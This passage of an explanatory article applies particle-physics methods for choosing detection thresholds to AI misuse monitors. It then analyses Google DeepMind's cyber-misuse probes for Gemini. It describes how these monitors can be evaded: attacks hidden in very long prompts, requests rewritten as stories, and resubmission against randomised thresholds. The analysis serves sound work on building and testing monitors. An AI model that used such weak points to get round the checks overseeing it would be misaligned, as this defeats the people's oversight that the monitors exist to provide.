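2 ds/s = (1 + 2ρ²b) db/(b + ρ²b²).

Rearranging gives the rule for where to stop:

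ds/db = (s/b) × (1 + 2ρ²b)/(2(1 + ρ²b)).

The left side is the ratio of true to false items at the threshold, and s/b is the average ratio among all items already flagged. When ρ²b is much less than 1, the right side becomes s/(2b), half the average ratio, as it does when the background is known exactly. When ρ²b is much greater than 1, the right side becomes s/b, and an item is worth flagging only if it is at least as likely to be true as the average flagged item. For the imaginary monitor, the break-even likelihood ratio would move from 42 toward 83.

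If a classifier ranks well, the items just above the threshold always contain a smaller share of signal than the flagged items do on average. The threshold therefore has to rise as long as the systematic error dominates. It stops rising once b is small enough for the statistical error to matter again.

That limit also puts a ceiling on the significance. For a fixed threshold, more data increase s and b in proportion. The term ρ²b² eventually swamps b, and the significance levels off at

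s/(ρb).

The imaginary monitor with an error of 1% can reach at most 0.83 standard deviations, however much traffic it checks. To reach 5 standard deviations with an uncertainty of 10%, s must be at least half of b.

When s is not small compared with b, the simple ceiling is too generous. Letting the amount of data grow without limit in the full AMS gives

(1/ρ) × √(2[s/b − ln(1 + s/b)]).

The blind network's region in the 600 GeV model has an s/b of 0.99, so its score at 50% uncertainty cannot exceed 1.56. Its actual score was 1.55, so more collisions would have barely raised it. The ceiling is 5.7 for the cross-entropy network's region and 12.8 for the aware network's.

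Elwood and Krücker also repeated the comparison with ten times as much data. At 50% uncertainty, the aware network reached a significance of 9.9 ± 1.6 and the cross-entropy network 6.4 ± 0.7. If these figures are for the 600 GeV model, as the context suggests, the extra data raised the cross-entropy network's significance from 4.8 to 6.4, a factor of only 1.3. Without systematic error the factor would have been √10, or 3.2. Reaching 6.4 must also have required a stricter threshold, since the ceiling for the old region was 5.7.

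The best threshold therefore depends on the amount of data, unless the background is known exactly and the signal is small. Suppose, for illustration, that s grows as the three-quarters power of b when the threshold falls. The rule is then satisfied when ρ²b = 1, so the best threshold lets through 1/ρ² false items whether the data cover a day or a year. That is 100 items for an error of 10% and 10,000 for an error of 1%. With ten times the data, the threshold must rise to keep b at that number, and the significance grows by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.2.

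All of this assumes that ρ is the same at every threshold, as it was in Elwood and Krücker's test. It may not be, because people usually know least about the rare harmless items that score high. A stricter threshold protects against an uncertain background only if ρ does not grow too quickly as the threshold becomes stricter. If ρ grew in proportion to 1/√b, for example, σ_b² would be proportional to b, and the rule would go back to s/(2b).

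### Fitting all the scores

With a single threshold, an item just above it counts the same as an item scoring 0.999, and items below it don't count at all. To measure a signal, physicists often fit a histogram of all the scores instead. They estimate the signal strength, the observed amount of signal divided by the amount that theory predicts. The fit includes nuisance parameters, adjustable quantities that represent possible errors in the background or the detector.

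Wunsch, Jörger and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal statistical inference in the presence of systematic uncertainties*, trained a network to minimize the uncertainty in the signal strength estimated by such a fit. At each training step, they put the network's scores into eight bins, wrote down the likelihood of the bin counts with the nuisance parameters included, and calculated the uncertainty from the likelihood's curvature. Because a histogram has no useful gradient at its bin edges, they replaced it with a smooth approximation when updating the network.

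They first tested the method on two artificial clouds of points, where the position of the background cloud was uncertain and the best possible answer was known. Cross-entropy fell short of the optimum by 19% and the new loss by 4%. They then used four variables from the 2014 Higgs challenge data and assumed a 10% error in the energy carried away by unseen particles. The uncertainty on the signal strength fell by 12%, from about ±0.69 with cross-entropy to ±0.61 with the new loss. The correlation between the signal strength and the energy error fell from 69% to 4%, so the network had learned to use information that the error barely affected.

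Part of that 12% may be unrelated to systematic uncertainty. When Wunsch and colleagues trained on the same loss without the nuisance parameter, they got ±0.65, about halfway between the other two results. They consider this similar to the cross-entropy result, and it is hard to tell whether the difference is real without repeated trainings.

*Development of systematic uncertainty-aware neural network trainings for binned-likelihood analyses* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) reports a larger test of an improved version of the method. The test used the background model, with 86 sources of uncertainty, from a published Higgs measurement by CMS, one of the two general-purpose detectors at the Large Hadron Collider. For a network that only separates signal from background, the expected uncertainty on the signal strength fell by 25%, from about ±0.61 to ±0.46. The statistical part rose slightly, from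 ±0.29 to just over ±0.30, because the network avoided regions with large systematic errors. These figures are medians over 100 trainings, so the gain is not due to one lucky run. However, they are expected results from a dataset constructed to match the model exactly.

In the same tests, ordinary cross-entropy with more informative labels achieved most of the first aware network's improvement. When the network sorted events into two kinds of signal and five kinds of background, cross-entropy gave about ±0.48, almost as good as the aware network with only two classes. Adding the uncertainties to the loss then brought the result to ±0.41, a further gain of 15%.

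The CMS Collaboration makes two qualifications that matter for a monitor. The first is that this kind of training has no effect on a pure normalisation error, which multiplies the background by the same factor at every score, because all regions are equally affected. The training did help Elwood and Krücker with an uncertainty of this kind, because they counted events in only one region. In a fit to the whole histogram, the size of the background can be estimated from the low-scoring bins, but the only protection for a single count is a higher ratio of signal to background. A monitor's operators know the total amount of traffic but are uncertain about the share of harmless items that score above the threshold. This is an error in the shape of the score distribution, and the low-scoring traffic can't be used to correct it unless someone knows how the two ends of the distribution move together.

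The second qualification is that the uncertainty may be described wrongly. Suppose the simulation fails to match the data for an unknown reason, and an unrelated error allowance happens to be wide enough to cover the mismatch. An uncertainty-aware network will move toward regions where the allowance is small, but the mismatch may still be present there. The analysis would then give a less accurate result with a smaller stated uncertainty.

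Mohr, Quiroga Triviño and colleagues (2026), in *An Optimal Observable Machine for reinterpretable measurements in high-energy physics*, reused the CMS method in simulations of a recently observed excess of events that may come from a top quark and its antiparticle briefly binding together. The method again improved the overall precision but slightly increased the statistical error. Giving a cross-entropy network 29 input variables instead of three also improved the precision significantly.

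### A competition with hidden errors

The FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Challenge, which Chakkappai and colleagues summarise, tested different methods under the same uncertainties. Some of its organisers had run the 2014 challenge, but this time entrants had to report an interval for the signal strength that would contain the true value 68% of the time. Benato, Bhimji and colleagues (2024) explain in *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* that the score rewarded narrow intervals and penalised those that contained the true value too often or, more harshly, too rarely.

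Each simulated experiment had on average about 1,015 Higgs events and 1.05 million background events. The organisers applied six hidden shifts, three that distorted the measured energies and three that changed the amounts of background. The shift in the total background had a standard deviation of 0.1%, or 1,050 events, which is slightly more than the entire signal. Before any selection, ρ²b is therefore about 1. Removing most of the background makes this shift small compared with the statistical error, but the energy distortions can still change how much background survives the selection.

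Two entries tied for first place, with final scores of −0.576 and −0.582, far ahead of the third at −2.16. Neither put the significance into its training loss. A team from the Institute of High Energy Physics in Vienna trained a classifier on simulated events without shifts and calibrated its outputs. It trained a second set of networks to estimate how the energy distortions change the probability of each kind of event. The team then fitted the signal strength and all six shifts together. It divided the events into six groups, two rich in signal and four used mainly to measure the shifts. Using each event's likelihood ratio instead of a histogram made the expected interval 20% narrower.

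Ibrahim Elsharkawy of the University of Illinois, the other winner, trained a classifier with a cross-entropy loss on examples that already contained random shifts. Some of the classifier's inputs came from generative models whose outputs stay fairly stable when the energies are distorted. He then fitted a histogram of the classifier's scores to estimate the signal strength and two of the shifts. The two winners' results were only weakly correlated, and Benato and colleagues conclude that neither had reached the best possible performance.

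Both winners used the data to estimate the errors, whereas choosing a threshold by significance takes ρ as given and moves the threshold to a region where the error does less damage. But estimating the errors works only when someone can describe them in advance. The organisers gave entrants a program that could produce any combination of the six shifts, and they say the challenge covers known unknowns but not unexpected ones. No such program existed for the news events that set off Anthropic's classifier for nuclear weapons.

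A follow-up in cosmology tested part of this gap. Entrants in the *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026) had to infer properties of the universe from simulated maps of how matter bends light. The best methods handled new random examples of the systematic errors very well, and their stated uncertainties were generally about right. But the ranking changed when the organisers tested the entries on model universes absent from the earlier data. The team that led on the earlier models was not among the top three when they averaged the two scores.

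Methods similar to the Vienna team's have also worked on real collisions. The ATLAS Collaboration (2024), in *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H\*→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel*, reanalysed existing data on Higgs bosons produced far above their usual mass. It replaced a histogram analysis with neural networks that estimate a likelihood ratio for each event. With the same collisions and event selection, the expected significance rose from 0.5 to 1.3. The observed significance was 2.5, but the expected values are the fairer comparison because chance can push an observed excess up or down. The gain came from using more of the information in each event, and the analysis does not show how much of it, if any, came from better handling of systematic errors.

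## Thresholds learned by gradient descent on a finished classifier

Retraining a classifier to allow for uncertainty takes time and computing power, and an operator who uses someone else's monitor may be unable to do it. Erdmann, Kasaraguppe and Mausolf (2026), in *Learning to bin*, instead keep the trained classifier's scores fixed and use an optimiser to choose the boundaries that maximise the expected significance. This extends the second stage of the method that most entrants used in the 2014 Higgs challenge from one threshold to many.

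Erdmann and colleagues released two tools for setting these thresholds. GATO adjusts them by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, and BOBR finds them by guided trial and error. GATO takes its main technique from research that optimises the whole analysis with a single optimiser. In *neos* (2022), for example, Simpson and Heinrich trained the network itself on the expected sensitivity of the final result.

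### From one threshold to several groups

Several boundaries split the events into groups, or bins, as in a histogram. Erdmann and colleagues calculate the AMS of each bin from its own s and b and add the results in quadrature:

Z = √(Z₁² + Z₂² + … + Z_K²).

Suppose the imaginary monitor's 50 true and 6,000 false flags fall into two tiers. The upper tier has 30 true and 2,400 false flags, and the lower has 20 true and 3,600 false. The tiers have significances of 0.61 and 0.33, which combine to 0.70. Counting all the flags together gives only 0.65, because it ignores the larger share of true flags in the upper tier. A third bin for unflagged traffic would add almost nothing, because the 50 acts of misuse that the monitor misses are spread among 993,900 harmless items.

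If the rates are known exactly, splitting a bin never lowers the total. In practice, the number of bins is limited because each split leaves fewer background events per bin from which to estimate b.

### How a hard boundary gets a gradient

Because a hard boundary gives the significance no useful gradient, GATO lets each event belong partly to several bins while the optimiser is running. The group's workshop talk, *Differentiable binning optimisation in multidimensional phase space* (2026), gives the formula for a single score x. The event's share in the bin between boundaries e₁ and e₂ is

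share = g(k(x − e₁)) − g(k(x − e₂)), with g(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function g is a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, and k sets its steepness. Suppose an event has a score of 0.92 and there is a single boundary at 0.90. With k = 50, 0.73 of the event counts as above the boundary and 0.27 as below. If the boundary moves up to 0.91, the upper share falls to 0.62. The expected counts s and b are sums of these shares, each multiplied by the event's weight, so they also change smoothly as the boundaries move, and the optimiser can calculate which way to move each one. With k = 500, the event would count almost entirely as above the boundary, as it does in the final analysis.

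For several scores at once, GATO represents each bin by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped hill with an adjustable centre, width and tilt. An event goes to the bin whose hill, multiplied by an adjustable weight, is highest at the event's position. The resulting boundaries can be curved. If q_k is the logarithm of that height for bin k, the event's share in the bin during optimisation is a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into shares that add up to 1:

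share in bin k = exp(q_k/T) / Σ_j exp(q_j/T).

The temperature T controls how blurred the boundaries are. Erdmann and colleagues start at T = 1, where many events influence each boundary and the optimiser can explore, and gradually lower T toward zero. By the end, the shares are close to 0 or 1, so the counts the optimiser uses are nearly the real ones.

BOBR proposes a set of hard boundaries, calculates the significance, and uses the results from earlier sets to choose the next one. It does not need to blur the boundaries, and it also works for objectives that have no gradient.

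### Penalties for unreliable bins

An optimiser that only wants significance will look for bins with almost no background, as entrants in the Higgs challenge would have done without the constant of 10 in their score. Erdmann and colleagues discourage this with two penalties. One grows with the square of the shortfall when a bin's expected background drops below a minimum, which they usually set at one event. The other grows in the same way when the relative statistical error of the background estimate goes above a limit r. For simulated events with weights w, that error is

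√(Σw²) / Σw.

If the weights are equal, the usual 50% error limit allows a bin whose background estimate is based on only four simulated events. At its strictest setting, the imaginary monitor raises five false flags on 100,000 harmless test items. Its estimated false-flag rate therefore has an error of 45%, which would pass.

A penalty discourages bad bins without forbidding them, so its strength matters. In one test, Erdmann and colleagues multiplied the error penalty by 0.02 when the limit was 50% and by 30 when it was 10%, and the errors ended up below or near the limits. Janik and Haack (2025), in *Using End-to-End Optimized Summary Statistics to Improve IceCube's Diffuse Galactic Fits*, trained a network to sort neutrinos from IceCube, a detector at the South Pole, into bins. A penalty on poorly estimated bins usually made the training unstable, so they smoothly faded such bins out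 of the calculation instead. Their uncertainty on the flow of neutrinos from our galaxy was about 33% smaller than with the standard bins, though the network also had extra information about the quality of each measurement.

### How much the learned boundaries gain

Erdmann and colleagues first tested the tools on artificial data with one signal and one score. They ran each optimiser 20 times from random starting points for 5, 10 and 20 bins. BOBR and both versions of GATO reached very similar significances, and all three beat equal-width bins.

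The next test had two signals and a classifier with three scores, one for each signal and one for the background. The objective was the geometric mean of the two significances, which keeps the optimiser from improving one at the expense of the other. The usual method assigns each event to the class with the highest score, then bins each class along that score. When the signals and background overlapped heavily, GATO's curved bins beat this method by about 20%, even when BOBR had optimised the one-dimensional bins. When the signals were in separate corners, the two methods did about equally well, because the task was nearly two separate problems with one score each.

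BOBR performed poorly with more than a few curved bins. Each bin in two dimensions has six parameters, so 20 bins have 120, which is too many to tune by trial and error, even with guidance.

The most realistic test used the simulated Higgs data from the FAIR Universe challenge. A classifier gave each event four scores, one for the Higgs signal and one for each of three backgrounds. GATO's bins gave about 15% higher significance than bins optimised along the Higgs score. Without systematic errors, the same gain would otherwise require about a third more data.

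Some of the 15% may come from the choice of baseline. The baseline dropped every event whose highest score was for a background, while GATO could use all of them. A better single score than the Higgs score was also available. Erdmann and colleagues trained the classifier with equal total weight on each of the four processes, so its Higgs score ranks events as if the three backgrounds were equally common, which they are not. Reweighting the four scores by the expected number of events from each process would estimate each event's ratio of signal to total background. If that estimate were accurate and the backgrounds exactly known, fine bins along this ratio would do as well as any bins in several dimensions. Erdmann and colleagues don't report this comparison for the Higgs data. They also mention no separate events for testing the boundaries after optimisation, so a little of the gain could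 be overfitting.

### Putting the background uncertainty back

All of these gains assume that the expected background is right. Erdmann and colleagues say their tests cover only statistical uncertainty, even though the FAIR Universe data were designed for studying systematic errors. Their penalty on the background estimate covers only the error from having too few simulated events. They suggest that a future objective could include systematic errors, through either another penalty or a full likelihood with nuisance parameters.

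Adding the squares of the significances is also wrong when one error affects several bins together. Suppose the false-positive rate of the imaginary monitor is uncertain by 1%, and the error raises or lowers the counts in both tiers of flags together. Treating the tiers as independent gives a combined significance of 0.62, but the correct value is 0.57. Splitting the flags into tiers still helps, since counting them all together would give a significance of 0.51.

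Conde, Folgado and Sanz (2026), in *Machine-Learning-Inspired SMEFT Simplified Template Cross Sections*, included the background uncertainty in a plain scan after training. They simulated collisions that produce a Higgs boson and a Z boson, and looked for an excess that a particular change to the standard theory would cause. Their simplest classifier draws a straight line across a plot of the Z's sideways momentum and the pair's combined mass. After training it, they tried lines with slightly different slopes and positions, kept the one with the highest AMS on the training events, and measured its significance on other events. The table shows the results for the most energetic collisions.

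| Uncertainty in the background | Line as trained | Line tuned for significance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.20 | 6.32 | 2% |
| 50% | 4.11 | 4.63 | 13% |
| 100% | 2.16 | 2.95 | 36% |

Tuning matters more as the background becomes less certain, but it recovers only part of the lost significance. Raising the uncertainty from 30% to 100% lowers the significance of the trained line by 4.0, and tuning recovers 0.8. In the least energetic collisions, the gain from tuning at 100% uncertainty was within the errors.

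Conde and colleagues point out that these significances leave out most of the backgrounds a real experiment would face, so only the comparison between lines is informative. That comparison also assumes a known uncertainty that is the same on both sides of every line. In *Development of systematic uncertainty-aware neural network trainings for binned-likelihood analyses*, the CMS Collaboration expects that machine learning's advantage may shrink or vanish when systematic errors dominate a measurement, unless the training accounts for them. GATO's 15% gain could shrink or vanish for the same reason.

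### Learned cuts on the inputs

Physicists sometimes prefer to set thresholds on the measured quantities themselves, because anyone can read and check a rule such as "at least 50 GeV of missing momentum". The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of thresholds, and gradients help search them.

Hance and Robles (2025), in *Learning Selection Cuts With Gradients*, give each input its own sigmoid threshold and multiply the results, so that an event scores near 1 only if it passes every cut. They aim for a chosen signal efficiency, or catch rate, and leave significance for future work. Their main loss is

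α × (target efficiency − actual efficiency)² + β × background efficiency,

where background efficiency is the false-positive rate. On artificial data with ten inputs and a target of 93%, the learned cuts kept 92% of the signal and 2.7% of the background. The same cuts trained on cross-entropy kept 93% of the signal and 5% of the background. The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Hance and Robles describe the two sets of cuts as nearly identical, and the caption to their plot of the cross-entropy cuts puts the background at 3%.

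This loss pushes the threshold toward the target efficiency but doesn't guarantee it. With the typical values of α = 10 and β = 0.1, the optimiser will stop one percentage point short of the target if gaining that last point of signal would also admit two points of background. An operator who has promised a fixed catch rate or false-positive rate would still need to check that rate on held-out data and adjust the threshold.

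Hance and Robles also found a numerical problem that applies to any monitor. In a network trained on cross-entropy, the thresholds for keeping 40% and 50% of the signal were 0.9999994 and 0.9999969. A system that rounds scores to four decimal places would treat them as equal. In log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], the same thresholds are 14.3 and 12.7, so storing and scanning scores as log-odds is safer.

Li and Sun (2025), in *Learnable cut flow*, learn their cuts by minimizing cross-entropy and calculate the significance only afterwards. In a test on simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, their cuts on three inputs reached an s/√b of 534, compared with about 488 for an ordinary neural network. These values are so high because half the test events were signal. The cuts kept 19% fewer signal events and 45% fewer background events than the network, but Li and Sun do not report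 tuning the network's threshold for significance, so a stricter threshold might have closed the gap. With all six inputs, the network did better, reaching 542 compared with 454 for the learned cuts.

Aly and Gerlach (2025) report a larger gain in *Differentiating a HEP Analysis Pipeline within the Scikit-HEP Software Ecosystem*. They rebuilt a simplified search for the Z′, a hypothetical heavy particle, so that gradients could pass from the final p-value back through the statistical fit and the histogram to three thresholds on the events. After 50 steps, which took about two minutes, the expected significance was roughly 50% higher than with a selection physicists had made by hand for a workshop.

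The comparison doesn't show how much gradients contributed. A grid with 20 values for each threshold has only 8,000 combinations, and Aly and Gerlach don't report how well the best one would have done. They also used the pipeline to adjust a small neural network, and don't separate the effect of that adjustment from the effect of the thresholds. Their fit lets the size of the main background vary but does not yet include a full set of systematic errors.

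### When a monitor would need gradients

The operator of a monitor with one score and one threshold doesn't need these tools. They can sort the labelled test items by score, go down the list while keeping running totals of s and b, and calculate the significance at each step. This finds the highest significance on the test set, whereas gradient descent can stop at a lower peak. The peak is equally likely to be a chance fluctuation with either method, so the operator would still want to average over the best thresholds, as in Strong's method, and use fresh data for the final check.

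Setting thresholds for several tiers on one score, such as "block", "send to a reviewer" and "log", is not much harder than setting one. With 100 candidate thresholds, a computer can try all 161,700 ways to place three boundaries. With more tiers, dynamic programming, a standard technique, can find the best boundaries on a grid without trying every combination, because the squared significances of the tiers add up.

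Gradients become useful when the monitor has several scores, because five probes with 100 possible thresholds each have 10 billion combinations. An operator looking for one kind of misuse should still first try training a small classifier to combine the five scores into one probability, then scan a single threshold. GATO is more useful when the operator wants to measure two overlapping kinds of misuse separately, as in the test with two signals. It can also optimise any function of the signal and background counts, so the operator could have it minimise the harm from misses and false alarms instead of maximising significance.

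Monitoring systems with several stages are another candidate, since what one stage lets through affects what the next can catch. The closest parallel in physics is a trigger, the system that selects within microseconds which collisions to keep. *End-to-end optimisation of HEP triggers* (Clarke Hall, Xiotidis and colleagues, 2026) simulated a trigger that compresses the detector's image, removes noise, groups the energy into jets and corrects their energies. The paper compared training the adjustable steps one after another, each on its own objective, with training them all together, mainly on cross-entropy for the final decision. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, training them together raised the share of Higgs-pair events that passed a threshold on the most energetic jet from 14% to 50%.

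Training the steps together improved the decisions included in the loss but made the energy estimates for weaker jets less accurate. As a result, a threshold on the jets' total energy, which was not in the loss, caught 19% of the same events instead of 21%. The large gain came from retraining the steps themselves, so an operator who can adjust only the thresholds between finished stages has no reason to expect a gain of that size.

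## How Google DeepMind sets the threshold of its cyber-misuse probes

At least one AI developer trains a misuse monitor on cross-entropy and chooses its threshold in a separate step, as the physicists do. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe small classifiers that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates on held-out prompts. This method is the closest published counterpart in AI monitoring to significance tuning, but the developers choose the weights themselves, whereas the significance formula derives their ratio from the data.

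### The probes

The probes monitor Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large language model, and classify users' prompts, not the model's answers. They cost very little to run because they use activations that Gemini already computes for every token. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to classify each prompt.

The probe they selected for most of their experiments takes activations from a layer halfway through Gemini. For each token, a small network computes a value v, which contributes to the score, and a weight α, which sets how much that token counts. For every run of 10 consecutive tokens, the probe then calculates the weighted average

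Σαv / Σα,

and the prompt's score is the highest of these averages. A short malicious request can therefore produce a high score even when a million tokens of harmless computer code surround it.

The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on the validation data.

### The weighted error

The error rates fall into three kinds. The formula that reproduces the published test scores is

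weighted error = (50 × F + 2 × H + 5 × M) / 57,

where F is the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, H is the false-positive rate on harmless security questions, and M is the share of attacks missed. If there are several test groups of one kind, their rates are first averaged. The harmless security questions include requests to explain a famous data breach or to check code for weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues accept occasional flags on these but want almost none on ordinary prompts.

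The weight of 2 affects the test score but not the threshold, because the validation data contain no harmless security questions. The paper's main list of datasets includes only ordinary short prompts and short attacks in the validation data. An appendix also includes long prompts and jailbreaks, but no harmless security questions. In effect, the team chose the threshold that minimises 50F + 5M.

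The threshold therefore does not depend on how often the probe flags professional network defenders. In the test, the selected probe flagged 6.7% of short security questions but only 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one harmless prompt in ten were a security question, the overall false-positive rate would be 1.3%, almost double the rate on ordinary prompts.

### From weights to a cost ratio

The weights of 50 on false alarms and 5 on misses apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so a single false alarm counts for much less than a single miss. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is misuse, so that a million prompts include 100 attacks. One percentage point of F is then about 10,000 false alarms, while one percentage point of M is one missed attack. The rule treats one point of F as equal to ten points of M, so 10,000 false alarms count the same as 10 misses, or 1,000 false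 alarms for each miss.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. Lowering the threshold slightly adds a small amount dF to the false-positive rate and takes an amount dM off the miss rate. The change pays if

5 dM > 50 dF, or dM/dF > 10.

The ratio dM/dF is the likelihood ratio of the newly flagged prompts, so the best threshold is at a likelihood ratio of about 10. The cost rule from the first section puts the threshold at (C_FA/C_miss) × (1 − π)/π. Setting this equal to 10 gives

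C_miss/C_FA = (1 − π)/(10π).

Kramár and colleagues publish neither a misuse rate nor a cost for either kind of error, so the misuse rate π has to be assumed. The table shows how much the results depend on it. The last column uses the selected probe's error rates on short test prompts.

| Assumed misuse rate | A miss counts as | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 false alarms | 12% |
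| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 false alarms | 1.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 false alarms | 0.13% |

In the validation data, a missed attack counts as much as only 1.7 false alarms, because the data contain 483 attacks and 8,283 ordinary prompts. Those counts alone give a very misleading idea of what the threshold implies for real traffic.

The weighted-error rule keeps the same threshold when the estimated misuse rate changes, as the significance rule does for rare misuse. The implied harm of a miss therefore changes instead.

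### What a different weight changes

Kramár and colleagues originally set the weight on misses to 1, then raised it to 5 because the first version missed too many attacks. They also tried hard limits on the false-positive rate, but found the sudden jumps in the resulting score confusing.

With a weight of 1, the threshold is a likelihood ratio of 50, and at a misuse rate of one in 10,000 a miss counts as much as 200 false alarms. The table compares the selected probe under both weightings with two other classifiers. One is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to answer yes or no, so it has no threshold to tune. The other is an attention probe, which takes a weighted average over the whole prompt instead of over short runs of tokens. Its threshold uses the weight of 5.

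| Test group | Selected probe, weight 5 | Selected probe, weight 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrongly flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Short security questions | 6.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% | 10.1% |
| Security conversations | 11.5% | 1.6% | 19.7% | 3.3% |
| **Missed** | | | | |
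| Short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| Long attacks | 3.0% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 87.9% |
| Attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 39.4% | 13.5% | 35.9% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 7.7% | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 69.6% | 20.7% | 43.4% |

On short prompts, the lower weight would avoid about 4,900 false alarms per million prompts and miss eight more of the 100 attacks. That is roughly 600 false alarms avoided for each extra miss, which is between the 200 and 1,000 that the two weights imply. Changing the weight may also have changed which of the 100 trained versions the team kept, so the difference in results may not come from the threshold alone.

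The choice of weight also affects whether the probe or the language model looks better. Flash has a lower weighted error than the selected probe when the weight is 5 (2.04% compared with 2.64%), but a higher one when the weight is 1 (1.32% compared with 0.88%). The paper's opening chart presents the improved probes as better than language models, which fits the earlier weighting but not the main results.

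Neither classifier is better on every kind of input. They miss the same share of short attacks, but Flash raises fewer than half as many false alarms on ordinary short prompts. The probe raises fewer false alarms on security questions and catches more of the known jailbreaks, while Flash is much better at recognising attacks that build up over several turns or are hidden in a story. Some of these differences are based on few examples. The percentages for harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the selected probe apparently flagged seven of 61 conversations and Flash flagged 12.

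A physicist maximizing significance would choose a stricter threshold than either weighting produces. If the background is well known, a weight of 1 gives about 1.7 times as much significance on short prompts as a weight of 5. Even with a weight of 1, the threshold is too loose to maximize significance. The prompts it flags have an average likelihood ratio of about 400, so the significance rule would put the threshold at a ratio of at least 200, half that average. At a misuse rate of one in 10,000, a miss would then count as at most 50 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues instead loosened the threshold when they saw how many attacks the stricter version missed.

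### When the traffic changes

The team deliberately made the validation and test data different. For example, the ordinary prompts in the test data are all about coding, while none in the validation data are. The change in prompt length did the most damage. The long ordinary test prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, but the team trained all but one comparison probe only on short prompts, because long ones take a lot of compute to process.

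The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. It averages over the whole prompt, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can outweigh a few harmful ones. A simpler probe that gives every token equal weight missed 99%.

Other probes failed the opposite way, by flagging too many harmless prompts. One design takes the highest value in the prompt for each of 20 learned measures, then adds them up. It caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts, compared with 1.1% of the short ones. The harmless requests in both tests came from the same collection, and the main difference was the code added to the long prompts. The maximum over a longer prompt is more likely to be high by chance, so a threshold that works on short prompts can be far too low for long ones.

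The selected probe's false-positive rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%. The higher rate represents about ten false flags among 812 long prompts, so the increase could be due to chance. The other design's jump from 1.1% to 82% is much too large to be due to chance, and no number of extra short validation prompts would have revealed it.

The weighted error can be low despite a failure of this kind. The attention probe's was 3.53%, better than the 4.50% of a probe that caught every long attack but flagged 6.5% of ordinary long prompts. This is possible because long attacks are only one of five attack groups, and the average over all five has a weight of 5 out of 57. An operator who expects attackers to exploit the weakest point would need to check each group separately.

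Adding long prompts to an attention probe's training data reduced the share of long attacks it missed to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute. Setting a separate threshold for long prompts would take less. The original attention probe flagged almost none of the harmless long prompts, so their threshold could be lowered, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

Attackers can also change the traffic on purpose. To simulate this, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack as a story and used an automated check to confirm that the answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these attacks, about five times its miss rate on plain short attacks. Choosing a threshold on plain attacks therefore doesn't guarantee any particular catch rate against people who keep rewriting their requests until one gets through.

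### Two thresholds and a second opinion

A single threshold forces the probe to decide even when its score is close to the line. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade, in which a cheap classifier handles the clear cases and passes the rest to an expensive one. It has two thresholds, t₁ and t₂:

- At or below t₁, the prompt goes through.
- At or above t₂, the system flags it.
- Between t₁ and t₂, a language model decides.

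To find good pairs of thresholds, the team sorted the prompts by probe score and started with the language model judging all of them. They then moved prompts to the probe from either end of the list, with the probe letting through those from the bottom and flagging those from the top. At each step, they chose the move that added the least weighted error per language-model call saved. They smoothed the error curve for each end so that one noisy prompt would not prevent a series of worthwhile moves. This produced a curve of the lowest weighted error for each number of language-model calls.

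Some handovers reduce the error because the probe is right about prompts that the language model gets wrong, so the combination can have a lower error than either one alone. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

That saving depends on the share of prompts that the probe defers to the language model. The paper gives this share at the lowest-error setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all prompts cost the same to judge, the cascade would cost about one-twelfth as much as Flash at 8%, and about one thirty-third as much at 3%. A fiftyfold saving would require a share of 2%, or deferred prompts that are shorter than average. In a service with a million prompts a day, deferring 8% instead of 3% would add 50,000 calls to the language model each day.

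The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The error bars overlap for most settings. The paper also describes setting the cascade's thresholds on validation data, but its plotted results came from sweeping thresholds on the test data. The lowest point on such a curve probably overstates performance slightly, for the same reason that the highest AMS in a scan did in the Higgs challenge. Kramár and colleagues consider the problem minor because they varied only one quantity along the curve.

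An operator with a fixed budget might want a cost between those of two settings on the curve. It could average that cost by choosing randomly between the settings for each prompt, but an attacker could then resubmit a request until it gets the more lenient setting. An operator that picks the setting with the lowest error doesn't need to randomize.

The cascade uses the same weights of 50, 5 and 2 to count errors, so someone still has to decide how bad a miss is. Its advantage is that a borderline score leads to a closer look instead of an immediate flag. The significance formula for a single threshold has no term for this option.

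### Newer Gemini models

Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind now uses in Gemini products, but they do not publish the probes' thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists many models released since the paper appeared in January 2026, including Gemini 4 Argon in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on safeguards that run while the model answers, post-launch monitoring, and tests of how well the safeguards cover cyber misuse. The 50, 5 and 2 weighting is firmly documented only for the experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the rule for current models may differ.

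## How Anthropic sets the thresholds of its Constitutional Classifiers

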